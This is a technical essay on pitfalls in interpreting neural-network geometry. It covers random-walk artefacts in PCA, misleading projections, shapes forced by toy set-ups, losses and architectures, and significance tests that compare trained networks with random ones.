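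Smoothness doesn't explain every wave, however. It produces mostly slow waves, and a wave's share of the variance falls steadily as its frequency rises. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied only on frequencies of 14 and above, and its inputs had no order along which they could vary smoothly.

### Random walks and training paths

A random walk takes an independent random step each time. In many dimensions, these steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA of a random walk should therefore give the cosines and shares in the table.

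Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived this result for any step distribution with zero mean and finite variance, provided the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. When they simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections were almost indistinguishable from the predicted cosines.

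The paper reports that the first two components explain about 80% of the variance, but its own formula gives 76%. It also divides by $n(n+1)/2$, which is the total before PCA subtracts the average, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The correct total for $n$ steps is $(n^2-1)/6$, which gives $6/\pi^2$ without rescaling. The paper's other figures, about 95% for 12 components and about 99% for 66, are correct.

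These numbers matter because researchers use PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training. Earlier work had noted that most of the variance in such paths lies in two components, but this is also true of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, during training. Plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component had a larger share of the variance than in a random walk, especially late in training, which suggests that the weights drifted steadily in one direction. The parabola in such plots is not informative about training, since a random walk produces it too.

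The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* applies the warning to plots that follow activations from layer to layer. Each transformer block adds an update to the residual stream, so the stream is a running sum, like a random walk. The post argues that if the path looks like a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

The same comparison applies to the curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. Six components captured 95% of the variance in the 150 average vectors, but a random walk of 150 steps would have about 91% of its variance in six components, so the 95% figure alone is not strong evidence of a special structure. The case for the curve therefore depends on the experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues substituted false counts and changed the model's line breaks.

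### A random-walk null for language-model embeddings

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Progressive Cramming*. They kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce the first token of a text from it, then the first two tokens, then the first three, and so on as far as they could. The successive vectors for each text formed a path. In the main models, 30 to 100 principal components explained 99% of a path's variance, although the vectors had 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

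A running sum of random steps also has most of its variance in a few components, so the researchers built a null model from each path. They kept the sizes of the path's jumps but shuffled their order, gave each jump a random direction and added the jumps up again.

| Model | Average points per path | Components for 99%, real path | Components for 99%, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
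| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the three smaller models the real paths needed only 11 to 18% fewer components than the random walks, so random-walk behaviour accounts for much of their low dimensionality. In Llama-3.1-8B the real paths needed about 60% more components than the random walks, the opposite of what "surprisingly low-dimensional" suggests. In a plot of one 1,000-token path, the first two components explained 65.7% of the variance, less than the 76% expected from a random walk with equal steps.

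Tarasov and colleagues suggest that the Llama paths stay in one region for a while and then leap to another. To test this, they shuffled the order of the real jumps without changing their sizes or directions. If the paths do follow this pattern, the sizes of successive jumps should be more strongly correlated in the original order than in the shuffled one. In Llama, the correlation was 0.44 in the original order and roughly zero after shuffling. Every Llama path passed the test, but only 10 to 12% of paths did in the two smallest models.

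The number of components is weaker evidence for this explanation, as the paper acknowledges. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein calculated that a walk pulled towards a central point spreads its variance more evenly than a free walk, so such a pull could also produce a high number of components.

### When the PCA plot hides a ring

PCA uses only the variances and correlations in the data, which can be the same for very different shapes. Dyer and Kording show a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur that all have the same principal components.

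A ring can look like two clusters in a PCA plot. Suppose activation vectors lie around an ellipse with variance 4 along its long axis and 1 along its short axis, and also vary in an unrelated direction with variance 2. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the long axis and the unrelated direction but drops the short axis, so the ring appears edge-on. If the points are spread evenly in angle, 29% of them lie more than nine-tenths of the way from the centre to either end, so the plot has two dense bands with a sparser middle.

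*Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) argues that something similar happened with a published example. The data are nine measurements each of 88 fossil teeth from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal. The first two components explain about 94% of the variance, and the teeth seem to cluster in one part of the plot. Marchetti's t-SNE plot shows a ring instead, and a topological method for detecting holes also finds a hole.

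The ring depends heavily on how Marchetti measured distance. It is clear with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With ordinary distance, t-SNE doesn't show the ring, and the topological method finds several moderate loops but no dominant one. Marchetti regards cosine distance as better suited to noisy data. But ignoring length places every point at the same distance from the centre, and because these data are nearly flat, a filled disc of teeth would also become a ring.

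Marchetti's other argument is that the cosine distances between pairs of teeth pile up at both extremes, as they do for random points on a circle. A filled disc would give the same pattern, because cosine distance doesn't depend on how far points are from the centre, and so would two clusters on opposite sides of the centre. A more direct check is to count the points near the centre. In an evenly filled disc, a quarter of the points, or about 22 of the 88 teeth, would lie within half the radius, while a thin ring would have none there. Until someone reports that count, the ring is unconfirmed.

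### Any picture from a chosen plane

PCA chooses its plane by a fixed rule, but researchers can also search for the plane in which the data look most interesting, which statisticians call projection pursuit. Some methods are designed to detect one particular shape. For example, jPCA is designed to detect rotation, and Dyer and Kording cite evidence that it can show rotation where none exists.

With few enough points, the search always succeeds. Take $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in at least $n-1$ dimensions, and draw any $n$ points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on paper. The aim is to find a matrix $W$ with two rows, and a shift $b$, such that $Wx_i + b = y_i$ for every point. Subtracting the equation for the last point leaves

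$$W(x_i - x_n) = y_i - y_n, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n-1.$$

If the points are in general position, the $n-1$ differences on the left are linearly independent. A linear map can send independent vectors anywhere, so a suitable $W$ exists. (An orthogonal projection onto the plane gives the same picture up to a stretch or skew.) The activations of a 64-neuron layer on 65 inputs can therefore be projected so that the points spell out a word, and the same is true of 65 random vectors.

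A linear probe fitted to map coordinates is a search of this kind. The researcher records a language model's vectors for the names of many cities, trains the probe to predict latitude and longitude, and plots the predictions. With 4,096 dimensions and 3,000 cities, an unrestricted probe can produce a perfect world map from pure noise. The fit is no longer perfect when there are more points than dimensions, but a probe on $d$ dimensions and $n$ points still explains on average a share $d/(n-1)$ of the variance in random targets unrelated to the vectors.

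| Number of inputs | Fit to random targets, 64 dimensions | Fit to random targets, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 0.06% | 4% |

A fit of 41% means that predicted and true positions have a correlation of about 0.64, enough to produce a blurred but recognisable map. Penalising large weights reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

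Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 that, under fairly mild conditions, most random projections of high-dimensional data look approximately Gaussian. This is why a striking view seems so convincing, but a view found by searching should be compared with the most striking view that the same search would find in data without the structure.

### Checking the plane and the shape

The most useful check on a fitted plane is to choose it using some of the points and plot the others. A similar check made a large difference when Tarasov and colleagues trained one shared 256-dimensional subspace on 50 texts. They could store an average of 742 tokens per text in it, but the average fell to 8.7 when they froze the subspace and tried 50 new texts, so the first result did not show that a single subspace could serve for text in general.

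The held-out points have to be independent of the others. A probe that recognises only which country a city belongs to will place a held-out French city correctly if it has seen other French cities, so a better test leaves out whole countries. Holding out every other step of a random walk also fails as a test, because each missing point lies close to its neighbours and lands on the same arc. Holding out a second, independent walk works because that walk will have almost no variance in the first walk's PCA plane.

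Researchers should test arcs and waves against a null model that keeps the order of the points. Shuffling the points destroys the smoothness that causes the artefact, so real data will almost always look more structured than shuffled data. For a path, the null can be a random walk with the same step sizes. For years or character counts, the researcher can measure the average similarity between points at each separation and generate random Gaussian vectors with the same profile. If these also form an arc, smoothness is enough to explain the arc in the real data. Any other feature of the shape, such as a sharp corner at a particular year, has to stand out from many such simulations to count as evidence of real structure.

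The share of variance in the plane measures how much of the vectors' variation the plot captures. A plane chosen uniformly at random holds on average $2/d$ of the variance, or about 3% in 64 dimensions. A fitted plane that holds little more than this may show a real but minor pattern. The network might still need that pattern, as with the hard classification that Lampinen and colleagues could not see in their PCA plot, but the researcher can't present it as the layer's overall arrangement of its vectors.

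The toy model's six groups show why it helps to combine these checks. Suppose the researcher averages the vectors in each group and reports a plane in which the six averages form a perfect hexagon. This isn't yet evidence of a hexagon in the full space, because six points in 64 dimensions can be projected to form any picture. Plotting held-out inputs won't help, because new inputs from the same six groups have nearly the same averages. The researcher can instead measure how much of the variance between the averages lies in the plane. If the averages really form a hexagon, the plane contains all of it. If all six are equally far apart, there is still a plane in which they form a perfect hexagon, but it contains only two-fifths of the variance. The researcher can also distinguish these cases without a plot by measuring distances in the full space, since opposite corners of a hexagon are twice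 as far apart as neighbours.

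## Checking whether the toy set-up forces the pattern

If a layer has only two neurons, researchers can plot its activation vectors exactly, without t-SNE, PCA or a search for a good plane. Any shape in the plot is then present in the network. But the set-up may have produced that shape, through the narrow layer, a penalty on large weights, the activation function, the loss or the architecture. Researchers can test this by changing one of these at a time and seeing whether the shape changes too.

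### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues built compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a few hidden numbers $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With two hidden neurons and five equally important features, each nonzero in 5% of inputs, the best networks place the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon.

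To see why, suppose every direction has length 1, there is no bias, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The output for feature $j$ before the ReLU is the overlap $W_j \cdot W_1$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 for feature 1 itself, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the neighbours cause an error, and the total squared error is 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. The table compares this with two other arrangements, averaging over which of the five features is active.

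| Arrangement in two dimensions | Features represented | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 0.60 |
| Two pairs of opposite directions | 4 | 0.20 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.19 |

The pentagon wins narrowly. The trained networks also learn a small negative bias, which increases the pentagon's lead by cutting down the unwanted 0.31.

The pentagon works badly when several features are active. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the outputs without a bias are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. When each feature is active 5% of the time, only about one in ten inputs with an active feature has more than one. When features are always active, the network represents two of them in perpendicular directions and drops the other three.

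The pentagon also depends on having exactly two dimensions. In three dimensions, five features can avoid positive overlaps if three lie in a plane at 120° to each other and the other two point perpendicular to it in opposite directions. All the overlaps are then 0, −0.5 or −1, so the ReLU removes every error when one feature is active. In general, $m$ dimensions can fit $2m$ directions without positive overlaps, arranged as opposite pairs.

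Pentagons can still appear in wider layers if the network represents more than two features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 hidden neurons, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature had to itself:

$$\text{share of feature } i = \frac{W_i\cdot W_i}{\sum_j (W_j\cdot u_i)^2}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, rescaled to length 1. For a pentagon the share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. The measured values clustered at 2/5 and several other fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of conditions. This measurement doesn't require a plot, so it is a good way to check whether a shape from a two-dimensional model survives in a larger one. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and was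 probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

The regular shape also requires the features to be alike and independent. Making one feature more frequent pushes the others away from it. Making it rare enough replaces the pentagon with two opposite pairs and drops the rare feature, as the small difference between 0.19 and 0.20 would suggest. When six features were correlated, in three pairs that always switched on together, they formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became active more often, each pair merged into a single direction, until the network was doing the same thing as PCA.

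A small training set can change what the corners represent. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model with 10,000 rare features and two hidden neurons. With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered messily, but the hidden vectors of the examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The network had memorised the examples. With many examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. A pentagon in the hidden vectors could therefore come from five memorised examples or from five general features.

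Adam Jermyn, who replicated these results in a comment published with the paper, found that the switch to features came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. This happened at about 20,000 examples in the replication and about 5,000 in the original, and nobody identified the reason for the difference. The small-data polygons are regular partly because Henighan and colleagues rescaled all the examples to the same length to make them easier to memorise.

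### Grids and circles from simulated particles

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 17. Each network represents every number as a point in the plane, adds the points for its two inputs, and passes the result through 32 ReLU neurons to an output layer. After training, the 17 points often formed a circle or a grid. In a perfect grid, one step along a row always adds the same amount to the number, and so does one step along a column. The summed points for pairs with the same answer then tend to land on the same few spots, which makes the pairs easy to classify.

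The circles depended on weight decay. Muşat ran 100 networks at each of four settings and found no circles at the weakest and 18 at the strongest.

Muşat then tried to reproduce the shapes without a neural network, using 17 particles in a plane. Let $s$ be the sum of the positions of two particles and $s'$ the sum for another two. The second pair pushes the first by

$$\frac{s'-s}{\|s'-s\|} \text{ if their answers match}, \qquad \frac{s-s'}{\|s-s'\|^2} \text{ if they differ}.$$

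Sums with the same answer attract each other, and sums with different answers repel each other more strongly the closer they are. If $s$ and $s'$ point in broadly the same direction, an additional force of strength $f_a$ acts along the direction of $s'$, forwards if the answers match and backwards if they differ. This alignment force stands in for the effect of weight decay on the ReLU neurons. After 100 small steps from random positions, the particles also formed circles, grids and imperfect grids.

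| 100 runs of each | Circles | Average departures from a perfect grid, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Network, weakest weight decay | 0 | 102 |
| Network, second setting | 1 | 73 |
| Network, third setting | 12 | 40 |
| Network, strongest weight decay | 18 | 32 |
| Particles, $f_a = 0.5$ | 0 | 36 |
| Particles, $f_a = 1$ | 17 | 36 |
| Particles, $f_a = 2$ | 56 | 43 |

The simulation is good evidence that two dimensions, the addition table and a few simple forces are enough to produce these shapes. Muşat also concludes that the forces "fully account" for the shapes in the networks, which is a stronger claim. The alignment force was designed to explain the circles, and the close match between 17 and 18 depends on setting $f_a = 1$. Comparing the formulas with the actual gradients during training would test the claim more directly. Muşat's automatic test for circles is also lenient. It accepts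 any embedding in which the farthest point is less than 1.2 times as far from the origin as the nearest, and ignores the order and spacing of the numbers.

Changing the embedding size shows which parts of the pattern come from the task and which come from using a two-dimensional embedding. Networks with wider embeddings also form circles, but they use several at once, while two dimensions have room for only one. The single circle in Muşat's plots therefore comes partly from the narrow embedding. With that embedding, accuracy on new pairs averaged only 60 to 77%.

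### Directions set by the activation function

Rotating the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' model doesn't change the network's outputs, because $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$ for any rotation $O$. With an ordinary activation function in the hidden layer, the pentagon's orientation relative to the neurons' axes does matter, because the function acts on each neuron separately. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, many neurons each came to represent a single feature.

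Bird isolated this effect with two versions of the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

$$f_{\text{ordinary}}(x) = (\tanh x_1, \dots, \tanh x_n), \qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The isotropic version shortens the whole vector without changing its direction. For the vector (1.41, 0), which lies along an axis, both functions give a vector of length 0.89. For (1, 1), which has the same length but lies on a diagonal, the isotropic function again gives 0.89, while the ordinary one gives 1.08. Later layers can use the way the ordinary function's output length depends on direction, so training may favour some directions over others.

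Bird trained ten autoencoders on small colour photographs, five with ordinary tanh and five with isotropic tanh, and otherwise identical. During training, the hidden vectors gathered into narrow beams along the axes or diagonals with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with isotropic tanh. Ordinary and isotropic versions of another function, the leaky ReLU, differed in a similar way. The layer that Bird examined came before any activation function, so the function couldn't have shaped its vectors directly. It must have acted through training, by changing which hidden vectors were useful to later layers.

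These networks show that removing the special directions removes most of the clustering. An earlier experiment moved the special directions instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, applied tanh along directions other than the neurons' axes. If $R$ is a rotation, the simplest function of this kind is

$$f_R(x) = R\,f_{\text{ordinary}}(R^\top x).$$

Bird then took two of the new directions at a time, swept a cone around the plane they define, and measured the share of hidden vectors inside the cone at each angle. In trained networks this share peaked at the new directions, so the clusters had followed the activation function. The pattern was absent before training and when Bird repeated the sweep with random directions or the original axes.

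This is strong causal evidence, although it comes from small autoencoders. In some planes, up to about 90% of the data fell inside the cone, and in others almost none did, which suggests that the vectors gathered around only some of the special directions. In the later experiments, deeper networks with isotropic tanh also formed some clusters, but these did not line up with the axes. Bird interprets them as clusters that the task favours.

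Bird's plots needed their own controls because each one combines many planes that share the same axes. Random Gaussian vectors sometimes showed faint clusters along the axes, and a random linear map of all-positive data showed clear clusters along the diagonals. Subtracting the average and rescaling the data removed most of the diagonal clusters. Neither artefact explains why narrow beams grew during training with one function but not the other.

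The researcher could apply the same manipulation to the toy model with six groups by replacing the activation function with $f_R$ and training again. Any groups that the function caused should then move to the rotated directions. Repeating this with several rotations and seeds would show whether the movement is consistent.

### Class clusters from the loss

A classifier's loss can produce clusters by itself. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho trained image classifiers with three architectures on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the vectors for each class shrank towards their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine between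 any two of them approached

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The class averages were equally spaced and as far apart as possible, forming a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. The output layer also came to assign each input to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called the whole pattern neural collapse.

A simplified model explains most of it. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, removed everything below the last hidden layer, and *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) uses the same simplification. The hidden vector $h_i$ of each training example becomes a free variable that training can adjust directly. With the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$ and a small penalty on length, the part of the objective that involves $h_i$ is

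$$\ell(Wh_i + b,\, y_i) + \lambda\|h_i\|^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the example's label and $W$ and $b$ belong to the output layer. For any fixed $W$ and $b$, this expression is strictly convex in $h_i$, so it has exactly one lowest point. That point depends on the label and on nothing else about the example. All the examples of a class therefore have the same best vector, and they collapse onto it.

Mixon and colleagues observed neural collapse in their version of the model, which contains no images and no network to process them. That version is therefore a useful null model for a classifier. If the toy model's six groups match six labels and the layer comes just before the output, the researcher should expect six tight clusters whose averages have cosines near −0.2, or angles of about 102°. The output layer would also assign each input to the nearest cluster centre, much as in the anchor story.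 The network could then be using the centres, as claimed, but this would be a well-known consequence of training a classifier.

A simplex of $C$ points needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) shows that classes still collapse when there are too few dimensions for a simplex, but their centres form other shapes. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) proves that in two dimensions, the best directions for $K$ classes are equally spaced around a circle. Five classes therefore give a pentagon, even if nothing in the task resembles the rare features in Elhage and colleagues' model. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) gives a practical example, a digit classifier whose last hidden layer has two dimensions. It hypothesises more generally that class centres become equally spaced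 when there are too many classes for a simplex.

The theorem doesn't determine which classes should be neighbours, because swapping two labels leaves the optimum unchanged. Suppose ten digit classes form a ring, and 4 and 9 are next to each other in nearly every run. The ring is expected, but the consistent neighbours would be evidence about the images or how the network processes them.

The researcher can test whether the loss caused the clusters by keeping the inputs and architecture but training on a different objective, such as reconstructing the input. Clusters that appear only when the network is trained to classify probably come from the labels. Measuring an earlier layer also helps, because the argument with free vectors applies directly only to the layer before the output.

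### Clusters from attention alone

In a transformer, even the architecture can gather vectors together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, studied a simplified transformer that consists of the same attention layer repeated indefinitely. Each layer updates the vector of token $i$ by

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \Delta t\sum_j P_{ij}Vx_j,$$

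where $P_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the matrix $V$ transforms the information that passes between them, and $\Delta t$ sets the size of the step.

In the simplest case, $V$ is the identity matrix, so tokens pass on their vectors unchanged and the vectors grow from layer to layer. Dividing the right-hand side by $1 + \Delta t$ corrects for this growth. The update then becomes a weighted average of the token's own position and the other tokens' positions, so the tokens can never spread beyond the region they already occupy. The growth of the original vectors also makes attention more selective. Each token increasingly attends to the tokens that lie farthest out in a suitable direction, which Geshkovski and colleagues call leaders.

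They proved that every rescaled token ends up either at the origin or on the boundary of a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. In their simulations, nearly all tokens went to the corners, and there were usually far fewer corners than tokens. The proof requires the attention weights to meet a condition, but the weights don't have to be trained, and some simulations used random matrices.

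The shape depends strongly on $V$. If $V$ is minus the identity, all tokens collapse to the origin. If $V$ stretches one direction more than any other, and the attention weights meet a mild condition, the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel planes (or their higher-dimensional equivalents). Their positions along one direction then approach at most three values, but they can remain spread out in the others. A plot that includes this direction could show separate groups even though the tokens have not gathered around points.

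In most text generators, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) analyses a version in which all vectors have length 1. The first token then moves towards the direction that $V$ stretches most, or towards its opposite, and Yi describes it as an anchor for the tokens that follow. Earlier researchers conjectured that, when $V$ stretches different directions by different positive amounts, nearly all later tokens would end up at one of the same two points.

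Yi disproved this with a two-dimensional example. Let $V$ multiply the horizontal coordinate by 8 and the vertical one by 3. Put the first token at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.8, 0.6), and choose attention weights that make the second token give a third of its attention to the first and two-thirds to itself. Its update is

$$\tfrac13(8, 0) + \tfrac23(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2),$$

which is exactly twice its current position. After rescaling to length 1, the token stays where it is. Yi proved that this position also attracts nearby starting points, and in simulations about 38% of random starts ended away from the two expected points. Another example has three stable clusters, all at least 90° apart.

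A cluster around the first token, or several clusters elsewhere, can therefore arise without any training. This matters for claims like the one by Ruscio and colleagues that attention sinks, which are often first tokens, act as reference points. It doesn't refute them, because Yi's system leaves out most of a real transformer, including the feed-forward layers and word-order information, and uses the same weights in every layer. Yi says the results don't predict how many clusters a particular language model will form. They do mean that a researcher who finds clusters of token vectors should run the same architecture with random weights before attributing the clusters to training.

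### Anchors that a penalty imposes

Some networks have anchors because their designers put them there. If a researcher wants the vectors of group $k$ to gather around a chosen point $c_k$, the simplest way is to add a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_x \|h(x) - c_{k(x)}\|^2.$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more heavily the network is penalized for putting a vector far from its assigned point. The penalty can be useful because the researcher knows in advance where to look for a concept. But the resulting clusters are evidence that the penalty worked, and the network did not discover them.

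Penalties can also impose a shape without fixing every point on it. For example, an autoencoder that compresses colours to four hidden numbers might have an objective that penalises vivid colours for using the last two numbers and for having a vector whose length differs from 1. Vivid colours can then avoid both penalties only by lying on a circle. If another term pulls pure red towards (1, 0, 0, 0), the designer has chosen the circle and the position of red, but not where green and blue go or whether orange lies between red and yellow. A researcher can learn something about the colours and the network from those positions, although a further penalty that pushes different colours apart would explain even spacing.

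Changing the penalty shows how much of the pattern it causes. If the researcher moves $c_k$ and the cluster moves with it, the penalty set the cluster's position. The researcher can also set $\lambda$ to zero and continue training. If the vectors then drift apart, probably only the penalty was holding them together. If they stay together, the network may have come to rely on the arrangement, or the task may not require them to move.

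A paper that claims a network discovered anchors should therefore list every term in the objective, including any that fix lengths or push examples apart. If the network did discover the anchors, no term should specify them, and the clusters should still appear when the researcher removes the terms that indirectly favour clustering.

### Can a forced pattern be a learned strategy?

There is a good case that the pattern is not a strategy the network discovered. Mixon and colleagues' model has no inputs and Muşat's simulation has no neural network, yet both reproduce the pattern. A pattern that appears regardless of how a network processes its inputs isn't evidence of how the network processes them. On this view, the pentagon shows how five directions pack into a plane, and calling it the network's strategy adds nothing.

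The argument for calling the pattern a discovery is that a constraint doesn't arrange the vectors by itself. Elhage and colleagues' networks start from random directions, and training has to find the pentagon. This often fails in two dimensions, so they trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Other arrangements were also possible, including two pairs of opposite vectors with almost the same loss. Every efficient solution depends on some combination of task, loss and architecture, so if that disqualified a pattern, no network could learn a strategy.

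The second argument is more convincing when the pattern gives lower error than other arrangements the same set-up allows. The pentagon does this for rare features. Muşat's circles probably do too, since they were more accurate on new pairs than the other embeddings at every setting where circles appeared. At the strongest weight decay, the circles averaged 60% and the other embeddings 47%. Bird's clusters look more like a side effect, because they seemed to accompany larger reconstruction errors.

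Neural collapse is harder to classify. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new images and resistance to small disturbances improved while the classes collapsed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse can fail to carry over to test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. Tight clusters are an efficient way to reduce the training loss, but they don't reliably improve performance on new data or tasks.

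A pattern forced by the set-up supports only a limited claim, even if it clearly helps the network. The pentagon is a learned and efficient way to represent five rare features in two dimensions, but that doesn't make it likely that a language model with thousands of dimensions uses pentagons. The pentagon also isn't surprising once somebody has done the arithmetic. Similarly, if a researcher trains a six-class classifier and finds six clusters about 102° apart, training produced those clusters and the output layer uses them, but the theory had already predicted the angle.

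## Comparing the trained network with random ones

Theory predicts the angles between a classifier's clusters, but it doesn't predict most other patterns. A researcher can test whether training produced a pattern by running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. Sun's colour loops failed this test because they were more regular in untrained networks than in trained ones.

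### What a random network preserves

A random network can't do any useful task, so it may look like an easy thing to beat. But it keeps much of the structure in its inputs. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$, the average squared distance between the results is

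$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-Wy\|^2 = \|x-y\|^2.$$

With 64 neurons, individual squared distances typically differ from this average by about 18%. If the toy model's inputs come in six well-separated kinds, these vectors will form six groups before training begins.

A ReLU distorts the distances but keeps their order, at least roughly. If two inputs lie at an angle $\theta$, a very wide random ReLU layer without biases gives vectors whose cosine is

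$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs at 60° to each other have a cosine similarity of 0.5 before an untrained layer and 0.61 after it. For inputs at 90°, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.32. The layer still maps more similar inputs to more similar vectors, so a probe can often succeed on it even though it has learned nothing.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual dimensions of three language models for readable features. Randomly initialised copies scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper attributes the excess to similarities between the input vectors that pass through the random layers. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, so training made the features more readable than they were in the random copies.

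### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy or a silhouette, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then draws $B$ random networks and repeats the whole analysis on each, including any probe training or clustering. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least } T}{B+1}.$$

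The extra 1 in both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

Suppose the toy model's six groups have a silhouette of 0.30, and the researcher also clusters the vectors of 99 random networks into six groups. If none reaches 0.30, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$. If four do, $p = 5/100 = 0.05$. If thirty do, $p = 0.31$, and there is no good evidence that training produced the grouping. Twenty random networks are the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, because 1/21 is about 0.048. *The Signs Were Always There* used one random copy of each model, so this test could not give a p-value below 0.5 for any single model, however large the gap between the trained and random networks.

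The p-value also doesn't measure how much training raised the score. If 99 random networks score between 0.20 and 0.29, a trained network gets $p = 0.01$ whether it scores 0.30 or 0.90, so the researcher should report the scores too.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the test too lenient. With 12 independent layers and a threshold of 0.05, at least one layer would pass by chance 46% of the time. The researcher can correct for this by also taking the best layer of each random network.

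The same formula works for other kinds of random comparison. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identified six attention heads that seemed to account for most of a particle-physics classifier's performance. Keeping only those heads gave a score of 0.953, and 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well, so $p = 9/201$, or about 0.045. The random sets all came from the same trained network, so this comparison tests the choice of heads and not the effect of training.

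### Probes on random language models

*Dead Salmons* applied its test to the film-review probe that had some success on a random BERT. This time the researchers used 1,000 sentences, averaged BERT's vectors over each sentence, and trained a probe at every layer of the real model and of 100 random ones. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than the probes on the random models at any layer. The gap between the trained and random models grew in the later layers, however.

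BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. But many reviews contain words like "awful" or "superb", and an average of randomly transformed word vectors still carries information about which words were present. The probe's success is therefore poor evidence of anything more sophisticated than that information.

Probes for parts of speech gave more mixed results. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random models, and their advantage over those models was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the input words.

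The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The 100 comparison networks kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the later blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and random blocks reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. The later layers therefore added to the map, but much of it was already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings were trained in every network, this comparison doesn't test whether training put geographic information in them.

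The benefit of training can vary greatly between tasks. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compared pretrained models of brain recordings with randomly initialised copies. On one task, the model BIOT scored 0.836 with pretraining and 0.835 without it. Another model, REVE, scored 0.767 with pretraining and 0.574 without it when distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. Without the random copies for comparison, BIOT's higher score would have looked like better evidence of learning.

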